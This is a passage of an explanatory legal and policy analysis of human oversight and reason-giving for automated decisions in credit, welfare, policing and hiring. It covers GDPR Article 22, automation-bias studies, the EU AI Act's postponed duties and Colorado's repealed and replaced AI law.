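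Ranking facts by the effect of changing each one alone would solve that case but fail in others. Suppose a model adds a single penalty if either of two facts is bad, and both are. Changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither fact would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't settle how to treat such joint effects. They find support in the law for choosing a reference close to the pass mark, since the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. The Wells Fargo method allows this, although its published illustration used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every factor.

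The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that failing to understand its own method is no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders using them must be able to check the approximation's accuracy, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. The circular did not say how accurate the approximation must be or how to test it.

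### The circulars' status in 2026

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided that it should not enforce or rely on the documents.

This had limited effect on the law, because the circulars had never imposed requirements of their own. They interpreted the statute, the regulation and the official commentary, and the notice duties in all three remain in force. Under the commentary as amended in July 2026, Regulation B still applies to every method of evaluating credit, including scoring systems. A lender that can't identify its reasons is therefore still in breach, however complex its model. Lenders no longer have the regulator's plain statement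 of that conclusion or its warning about post-hoc methods, which the commentary's section on notices doesn't mention.

A 2026 CFPB final rule changed other parts of Regulation B but left the notice duty unchanged. The rule removed the effects test, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it fell more heavily on a protected group, even if the lender intended no discrimination. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued on 29 October over the removal or narrowing of three protections.

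Enforcement of these rules is less certain than their wording. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that the CFPB was limiting its enforcement to areas where statute required it. State authorities, other federal regulators and applicants can still act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports an objection from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, that the framework fails to address the risk of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons. Examiners can see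 from the file whether a notice went out on time, but they have to test the model to find out whether the reasons in the notice are true.

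## Human review of automated decisions

Unlike the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit, Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when a decision is "based solely on automated processing".

### The word "solely"

Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loan applications a month. If the refusals go out automatically, the bank must rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR and usually provide the safeguards that go with it. If an employee first clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the bank can argue that the decisions are no longer solely automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply, even if the clicking takes only an hour or two of paid work a month and changes none of the results.

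*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) points out that any nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of such laws, so they may encourage organisations to add a person who merely approves the machine's output. Regulators tried to prevent this through guidance. The Article 29 Working Party told companies that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote that a decision stays within Article 22 even if a human has "rubber-stamped" it. The SCHUFA ruling closed part of the gap for credit scores, but banks must still work out for themselves how much their employees have to do.

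Other laws can create the same incentive. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, did not cover systems in which a human played a role. A supplier therefore had a reason to describe its product as having a "human in the loop" without further explanation.

### Approving a decision and being able to stop one

The phrase "human in the loop" covers two jobs. A loan officer who must sign every refusal is a necessary step, because no refusal goes out until she acts. A clerk who has an hour to veto payments before the system sends them is a monitor, because the payments go out unless she steps in.

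*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its terminology on this difference, calling the loan officer's role constitutive and the clerk's corrective. A compulsory signature is a necessary step in the decision, so it is constitutive even when it has become routine and the signer never opens the file. This helps to explain why the word "solely" offers so little protection.

Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person to be a necessary step in the decision. Baum and Laux argue that the oversight article of the EU's AI Act requires someone who is able and prepared to correct the system. One person often has both jobs. A bank, for example, may expect the loan officer who signs each refusal to also catch the software's mistakes, but signing hundreds of correct refusals does little to prepare the officer to spot a wrong one.

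The two jobs also require different evidence. A log of signatures proves that the loan officer was a necessary step. To prove that the clerk was an effective monitor, the company would have to show that she could recognise a bad payment and had the time and authority to stop it.

A monitor can oversee a system without watching every decision as it happens. She can review past decisions and adjust the system, which is too late for the people already affected but may help those it affects later. She can also set limits in advance. For example, a person can decide beforehand how sensitive a car's emergency brake should be, even though nobody can overrule it in the moment.

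### Forty-one oversight policies

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial kinds of American risk score, one that criminal courts use and one that helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate.

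| What the document asks for | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Human discretion to depart from the output | 14 | The developer's guidance for COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition in government |

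All ten documents on the risk scores are among the 14, so that count reflects his choice of tools as well as what legislators usually do.

His first conclusion is that people can't do what these policies require. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, typically to detain defendants whose scores supported release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the documents that call for "meaningful" involvement, the term generally means that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh other information. None of the documents explains how to tell whether a particular review was meaningful.

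Green also concludes that oversight duties make flawed systems look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges kept their discretion over how to use them. Allegheny County's human services department claimed that its tool would have few if any unintended adverse effects because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. If workers can't catch the tool's errors, that assurance helps the agency defend the tool and shifts the blame to the worker who handled the case.

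The second conclusion depends on the first, which is somewhat too strong. Calling a judge mistaken for detaining more people than a score recommends requires an independent standard of who should go free. Unequal treatment of people with equal scores is better evidence because it needs no such standard. Green also cites an evaluation that found staff in Allegheny County were able to override many of the tool's errors.

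His proposed remedy allows for such cases. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would have to publish evidence that its planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then need approval after a public review. The agency would have to do all this before using the algorithm, instead of relying on a caseworker to correct each decision afterwards.

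### Override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software recommended a profile based on 24 pieces of information, and a clerk could accept or reject it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. By another count, they corrected fewer than 4 per cent of results.

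The clerks had little time for each case, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. They had to justify their choice only when it differed from the computer's, so agreeing took less work. The low rate of disagreement does not show that they trusted the system. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work.

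Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff also worked around the system without openly correcting it. Some clerks chose which answers to enter to influence the resulting profile. The record would then show a clerk agreeing with a result she had arranged herself, so an override rate can miss human influence as well as exaggerate it.

In Spain, police who deal with domestic violence ask the victim a set of questions and enter her answers into a system called VioGén, which scores her risk from none to extreme. The score determines how much protection she gets. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard her house. Officers can raise the score if they think she is in more danger, but AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report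 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases.

In 2022, VioGén, the algorithm Spanish police use to assess domestic violence risk, rated Lobna Hemid in Madrid as low risk. The police accepted the score, and she went home without further protection. Her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). According to the same article, the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. In January 2025, after officials had faced questions about the system's effectiveness, the Spanish government announced a major overhaul (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

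### What an override rate can show

Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases with a system that gets 50 of them wrong, and the staff override it 6 times. Even if every override corrects an error, the staff have corrected only 12 per cent of the errors, and 44 people still get a wrong decision. If 3 of the overrides correct errors and the other 3 replace correct results with wrong ones, the total stays at 50.

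| Overrides in 1,000 cases | Largest share of 50 errors that they could have corrected |
|---|---|
| 6 | 12 per cent |
| 40 | 80 per cent |
| 50 | 100 per cent |

Forty overrides correspond to the higher limit for Poland and 50 to the Spanish rate. Spanish officers could therefore have caught all or none of the errors made by a system with this error rate, because the number of overrides sets only an upper limit on how many errors they caught.

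A low override rate doesn't prove that the review was poor, either. If the system had got only 6 cases wrong, the same 6 overrides could have corrected every error. VioGén may be a fairly good system that seldom needs correcting. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* compares the system's accuracy with the range considered good for cancer screening and concludes that it works. A criminologist who has compared such instruments told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was among the best available.

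An inspector can't judge the reviewers from an override log alone, because the log doesn't show how many outputs were wrong. That number is hard to establish for VioGén. A low risk score can be a reasonable estimate even if an attack follows, and a woman with a high score may be safe because the police guarded her.

Outsiders have also had trouble getting access. Eticas, a foundation that examines algorithms, began offering the Spanish interior ministry a free and confidential audit in 2018, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* describes how the foundation instead reverse-engineered the system from outside, with help from an organisation of women who had survived domestic violence.

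### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown errors by running experiments on cases whose answers they already know. Many of these experiments study *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

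| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderate | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30 per cent of the later ones wrong, so the figures don't predict what would happen with a real product in a clinic.

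A second experiment, run from Peking University Third Hospital, used a working AI system. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals judged whether knee scans from 200 patients showed a ruptured ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with the system's diagnosis and once without, at least 14 days apart. The researchers randomised which came first. They could then compare the two readings to see when the system had changed a clinician's mind.

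| Clinician's diagnosis, first without the system and then with it | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 79.9 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| Right, then wrong | 0.3 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Wrong, then right | 10.4 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0.3 per cent | 1.3 per cent |

The percentages are shares of all 8,000 assisted diagnoses. The clinicians were right 87.2 per cent of the time alone and 96.4 per cent with the system's help. The system itself was right in 90.9 per cent of cases (the total of the first column), so clinician and system together did better than either alone. When the system was wrong, the clinicians still reached the right answer about two-thirds of the time. This is much better oversight than Green's general conclusion suggests.

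Automation bias nevertheless accounted for 132 of the 290 mistakes that remained. When the system was wrong and the clinician had been right without it, the system misled the clinician about a quarter of the time. The bias affected clinicians at every level of expertise. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all denied that the system had misled them. Reviewers who are asked by an employer or inspector whether they think for themselves will probably say yes, whether or not they do.

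Giving the reviewer an explanation does not reliably solve this. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with deliberately biased AI models. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that these models lowered diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about 9 when the predictions came with explanations. With an ordinary model and explanations, accuracy rose by more than 4 points. Explanations therefore recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost with biased models, where oversight mattered most.

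### Conditions that help reviewers

The clinicians in the knee experiment had help that the Polish clerks lacked. Before the test, the researchers told them how accurate the system had been, showed them examples of its right and wrong diagnoses and warned them against relying on it completely. The system also gave a confidence level with each diagnosis. All the clinicians got the same preparation, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

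The relative skill of the person and the machine also matters. Wilson and colleagues summarise a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. The survey found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding people lowered performance where the AI was better than they were, but the combination did better where it was not. The knee experiment is an exception because its system was slightly better than the average clinician, yet the combination outperformed both.

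If the survey's pattern holds, a reviewer becomes less useful on average as the system improves, unless she has information the system lacks. The Polish questionnaire made a clerk choose one of 22 options to describe an unemployed person's main obstacle to finding work. The clerk spoke to the person face to face and could hear details the options left out, so she could have challenged the result on good grounds if she had been given the time and backing.

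One way to use this is to withhold the system's advice where it is likely to do harm. In the knee experiment, the researchers identified a range of outputs in which the system was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. By recombining the answers they already had, they estimated that withholding advice in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent. A separate simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding poor predictions helped when the human was the better judge, but showing every prediction was better when the system was.

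Reviewers also need time and motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. She must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own actions (which exhaustion can take away), and the intention to do the job properly. The Polish clerks had the formal power to intervene, but their workload and fear of supervisors undermined the other three conditions.

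Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI system had given to 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases and on the kinds of answer that the system marked badly. The workshops were small and recorded opinions without measuring accuracy. But *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions.

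A law that requires a person to look at every case can produce worse review than one that gives reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. Inspectors can also count how many cases a reviewer handles, but they can't count attention.

### Attempts to define real review

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and drivers brought cases against the company. Uber argued that its staff had taken part in the decisions, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their part was little more than symbolic. It treated the deactivations as solely automated, which gave the drivers a right to information about the logic behind them. The rulings show that a court will examine what human reviewers did, not just whether they were involved. However, the drivers had to go to an appeal court to establish this, and another company's review process might differ enough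 to need its own case.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) has since tried to give companies more practical help. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) offers tools for judging when human intervention could be meaningful, drawing on research, court decisions and its staff's experience. The AP adds that the scarcity of precedents in European and national courts does not make this easier.

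The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers may make regulations saying what does or does not count as meaningful. The Act rules out the argument that any human involvement is enough. But Green found the same word, "meaningful", undefined in seven policies, and unless ministers use their power, companies and courts will have to decide most of what it means in the Act.

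| Question | Human involvement under the GDPR's Article 22 |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The organisation that makes the decision |
| On what trigger? | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
| What must it do or achieve? | Involve a person to a degree the article does not specify, or fit an exception and provide safeguards |
| What evidence remains? | The organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance, but the regulation prescribes no log of what reviewers read, how long they took or what they changed |
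| Who checks it, and with what access? | A data protection authority or a court, usually after a complaint |
| What follows from failure? | An order, a fine or a claim for compensation |

The row on evidence is the easiest to improve. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously and rigorously assess whether human control works, because unassessed oversight may even make things worse for the people affected. An organisation could use the experiments' method, mixing 100 results it knows to be wrong into the ordinary cases and making sure none of them takes effect. If reviewers stopped 70, an inspector could compare that figure with last year's or another office's. Stopping only 12 would be strong evidence that the review isn't working, even if every file carried a signature. Neither the GDPR nor the UK Act requires such a test.

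## The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI Act: duties postponed or repealed before they applied

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is much more detailed than the GDPR about what a human overseer must be able to do. Its duties on AI for hiring, lending and similar uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved them to December 2027. Colorado also passed a broad AI law in 2024, but enacted a replacement in May 2026 before enforcing any of the original.

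### What Article 14 requires

Most of the EU AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment, credit assessment or policing, or because it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. Article 14 requires the developer to make effective human oversight possible through measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

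The article then lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected performance | How much she must understand, and how soon she should notice a fault |
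| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Whether her awareness has to reduce the number of wrong results she accepts |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | What counts as a correct reading, and how often she must reach it |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How much time and backing she needs to make that choice |
| (e) | Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts safely | What a safe halt means for software that ranks people |

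An inspector could test clause (e) by pressing the button, and could check the software for the override in clause (d). Neither check would show whether the overseer knows when to use the button or the override. Clause (b) is even harder to check. A developer could put a warning about automation bias on every screen, but people can know about the bias without noticing that it affects them, as happened with the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment.

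### What the deployer receives and must add

Article 26 requires deployers, such as employers that use hiring software, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The article sets no limit on how many applicants one recruiter may handle in an hour, so the Polish job centres' workload would not clearly have broken it.

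Other parts of Article 26 are more exact. The deployer must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work. A deployer whose system makes or helps to make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. An inspector could check compliance with each of these duties from dated records.

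Article 13 covers what the developer must tell the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with clear instructions. The instructions must state the accuracy found in testing, the known circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures from Article 14. The developer must report the system's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so an employer might not learn that a hiring tool makes more mistakes about older applicants.

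Article 13 also sets no minimum performance, so instructions that accurately describe a mediocre system could satisfy it, although Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Developers of hiring software judge their own compliance with all these articles before selling the product. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body.

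### How one clause becomes many questions

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's compliance staff and software developers to work out what these articles would mean for a hiring tool built on another company's language model. They divided Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items, then wrote 488 questions to help developers gather evidence on those items. Each item had between 1 and 22 questions, with an average of five.

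Clause (c) of Article 14(4), on interpreting the output correctly, shows why the number grows. The first question under it is what information and tools help overseers interpret the output, such as counterfactuals and measures of how much each fact counted. These are meant to let a recruiter see why an applicant got a certain score, so that she can spot and override errors.

Suppose the developer answers that the screen shows the five phrases in a CV that raised the score most. An inspector would still need to know how the software picked those phrases and whether removing them would lower the score. Recruiters might also misread the list, for instance by treating a phrase that the model merely associates with success as proof of skill. The developer could test recruiters with planted errors, but somebody would still have to decide how many correct answers are enough.

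Punzi and colleagues don't set that pass mark. Their 488 questions can expose a gap in a developer's evidence, but two companies could answer them all and still disagree about whether their overseers interpret the output correctly. The toolkit has not yet had the empirical evaluation they propose as future work.

Some of the evidence may also be out of the developer's reach. A company that builds a hiring tool on a closed language model is responsible for the tool's compliance, but under the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, it receives only a high-level description of the model, while regulators get the fuller documentation. The developer may have to rely on the supplier's description and on tests of the outputs, whereas with an open model it could examine how parts of a CV affected the model's internal representation of the CV. The AI Act requires the two companies to agree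 in writing on what information and access the supplier will provide, so a small developer has to negotiate with a much larger company for the evidence it needs.

### The missing standards

The EU planned to rely on harmonised standards to help developers work out how to meet the AI Act's requirements, as it has long done for products such as toys and machinery. Under this method, the legislature sets an essential requirement, and the Commission asks the European standards organisations for technical specifications that meet it. For the AI Act, those organisations are CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. A joint committee of experts drafts each standard, and the national members comment and vote. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

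From then on, the law presumes that a developer who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. The standard is voluntary, so a developer can use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the Act. For clause (c), a standard could describe how to test overseers on outputs with known errors and what to record. This would give developers and inspectors a common procedure, though they might still disagree about the pass mark.

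The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. The committee therefore started work while legislators were still changing the text, and it missed the deadline. Standards committees also work by consensus, which is slow when dozens of national bodies can object.

The job was harder because the AI Act protects fundamental rights without saying how much unequal treatment by an AI system is unacceptable. A committee that chose a figure would be making a political decision, but omitting one would leave that decision to developers.

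The Act lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself if the standards organisations refuse its request, deliver late or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. A developer who follows these specifications gets the same presumption of compliance as one who follows the standards. But the Commission would have had to answer the same difficult questions as the standards organisations. By July 2026 the common specifications were late too, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the duties.

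### The 2026 amendment

The amendment to the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties on AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

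The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 because the standards and other support for companies were late. The European Parliament and Council accepted this reason. They added that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties, and that keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final text fixes those dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

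The delay will affect some systems for much longer than 16 months. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model if the developer lawfully sold at least one before the deadline. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting Article 14. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

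Digital-rights groups such as EDRi opposed the postponement because it would leave people without protections that the EU had already enacted. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also expressed concern and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. That would have been a reasonable compromise, since a company doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses AI.

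The amendment also changed how specific some duties are. Since February 2025, the AI Act had required companies to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but under the amended text they need not guarantee any particular level. An inspector can easily check whether a company took some measure, but one short training video might now be enough to comply.

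The Commission also lost its power to impose a common template for developers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. The European Parliament and Council say this gives developers more flexibility, but a binding format would have made the plans easier to compare.

Enforcement became stronger in one area. The Commission's AI Office became the sole supervisor of certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems within very large online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose repeated penalties until a company complies. But an employer using a hiring tool from an independent developer will usually still answer to a national authority.

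### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability.

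Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, analyse the risk of discrimination, and record the steps taken to reduce it. It also had to list "any metrics" used to evaluate performance, but the deployer could choose them. The act did not require a particular statistical test or set a limit on differences between groups.

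A company that met these duties and any rules from the attorney general was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut the presumption with other evidence. In Edelman's account of employment law, judges took years to start treating a company's policies as evidence that it had not discriminated. Colorado's act created a similar inference from the start, but it also listed in detail what an assessment had to contain, which made an empty assessment easier to recognise than an empty policy.

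Colorado repealed its AI Act and replaced it with a narrower statute before the act's duties applied. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Legislators later postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an account by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes extensive industry opposition to the act and a working group that Polis set up to revise it.

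The AI company x.AI then asked a federal court to block enforcement. The attorney general agreed to wait and joined x.AI in requesting a pause, which the court ordered on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The order barred the attorney general from starting investigations or enforcement over violations that occurred up to 14 days after the court ruled on a forthcoming motion from x.AI. It also covered any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

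Polis signed the replacement within three weeks, on 14 May, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad support from both parties. Most of the new act, including its repeal of the old text, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 act therefore appears to have formally reached its start date on 30 June 2026, but Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general had confirmed he would not enforce it that summer.

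### An old notice and its successor

Both acts require a deployer to inform a person after AI contributes to a decision against her. *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) changed what she receives under Colorado law.

| Part of the notice | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None stated | 30 days after the decision |
| Reasons | The principal reason or reasons for the decision | No equivalent |
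| Role of the AI | How, and how far, it contributed | A plain-language description of the decision and the AI's role in it |
| Data | Its type and sources | Types, categories and sources on request, as far as the developer has supplied the information |
| Identity of the system | Not required in this notice | Its name, developer and any version number, on request |

The new notice is easier to check. An investigator can compare its date with the date of the decision and use the version number to find the software that assessed the person. Deployers must also keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

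Colorado's 2024 act would have helped a rejected applicant more than its replacement does. Suppose a landlord's screening software gives an applicant a low score because of an old debt, and the landlord rejects her. Under the 2024 act, the landlord would have had to name the debt if it was a principal reason. Under the replacement, he could say that the software scored her application and that he relied on the score. She could ask which categories of data it used and request a correction, but she might not know which entry to dispute. Federal law still entitles people refused credit to specific reasons.

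Colorado's replacement law states more clearly what human review requires. The 2024 act provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The new law gives a right to "meaningful human review" and, unlike the policies in Green's collection, defines the term. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the output and the main factors behind it. She must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and not "default to the system output". An inspector can check her training and authority from records, but would need a test such as planting errors in the output to tell whether she defaults to it.

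A deployer must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects 50,000 applicants a year could argue that reviewing them all would cost too much. The act gives regulators no method for weighing that cost against an applicant's interest in the job.

The biggest loss was the duty to look for discrimination. Colorado's replacement act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the yearly impact assessments. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, and the new act voids contract terms that would shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to somebody else. But a rejected applicant sees only her own result, and a pattern of discrimination usually appears only when somebody compares many applicants. Deployers would have had to analyse that risk under the 2024 act, but now the analysis is left to anyone who can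 obtain the data.

The industry had pressed for changes early. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, sent Colorado's legislators a marked-up version of the act seven months after it passed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the discarded duties as burdensome. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had supported the 2024 act but wanted stronger enforcement and narrower exemptions, including for trade secrets.

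The replacement law also depends heavily on the attorney general, who alone can enforce it. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before he sues. He must also write rules on the notices and on human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee.

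### Vagueness, cost and politics

On paper, both 2024 laws answered most of the six questions better than Article 22 of the GDPR.

| Question | AI Act: human oversight | Colorado's 2024 act: discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The developer designs for oversight, and the deployer assigns people to it | The developer and the deployer |
| On what trigger? | Selling or using a high-risk system | Supplying or using AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision |
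| What must they do or achieve? | Make "effective" oversight possible and assign people with the "necessary" competence | Use "reasonable care" against foreseeable discrimination |
| What evidence remains? | Technical documentation, and logs for at least six months | Impact assessments, for at least three years after the system's last use |
| Who checks it, and with what access? | National authorities, which can demand the documents | The attorney general, who could demand the documents |
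| What follows from failure? | A fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher | Action under the state's consumer-protection law |

The third answer is vague in both columns. In the EU, this vagueness contributed to the delay. Developers needed to know what would count as effective oversight, but the legislature had left much of the answer to standards that were not available.

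The amendment also delayed the duties to keep logs for at least six months, notify workers and have two people check biometric matches. None of these needed a technical standard, so vagueness can't explain their postponement. The lack of national authorities is a better reason, although legislators could have let the duties start and brought in enforcement later.

The same amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for this purpose if they can foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That phrase is about as vague as "effectively overseen", yet legislators gave companies less than five months to comply. But the political urgency was much greater, and an inspector can test an image generator by requesting a forbidden image, which is easier than testing a recruiter's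 judgement.

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. The Commission replied that there would be no pause, but proposed one four months later. The late standards were a real problem and a good argument for delay, but cost and political pressure probably explain why the delay was so broad.

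Vagueness mattered less in Colorado. The act already referred deployers to existing risk-management frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization, so it did not depend on new standards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Polis complained that the act created a "complex compliance regime". Kaplow's distinction implies that a law can be complex without being vague. The legislature removed the yearly assessments, which were among the easier duties to check, and wrote new phrases such as "commercially reasonable" into the replacement.

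President Trump added federal pressure in December 2025 by signing an executive order against state AI laws. The order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently. This was an objection to the act's purpose, so clearer drafting would not have answered it.

The vagueness of Colorado's act still made compliance more expensive. A deployer that could not tell what reasonable care required had good reason to pay for every document that might support the presumption that it had taken such care. A specific test for discrimination might have cost less and given the state more information, but the legislature would have had to choose the test and defend it against the same opponents.

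## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

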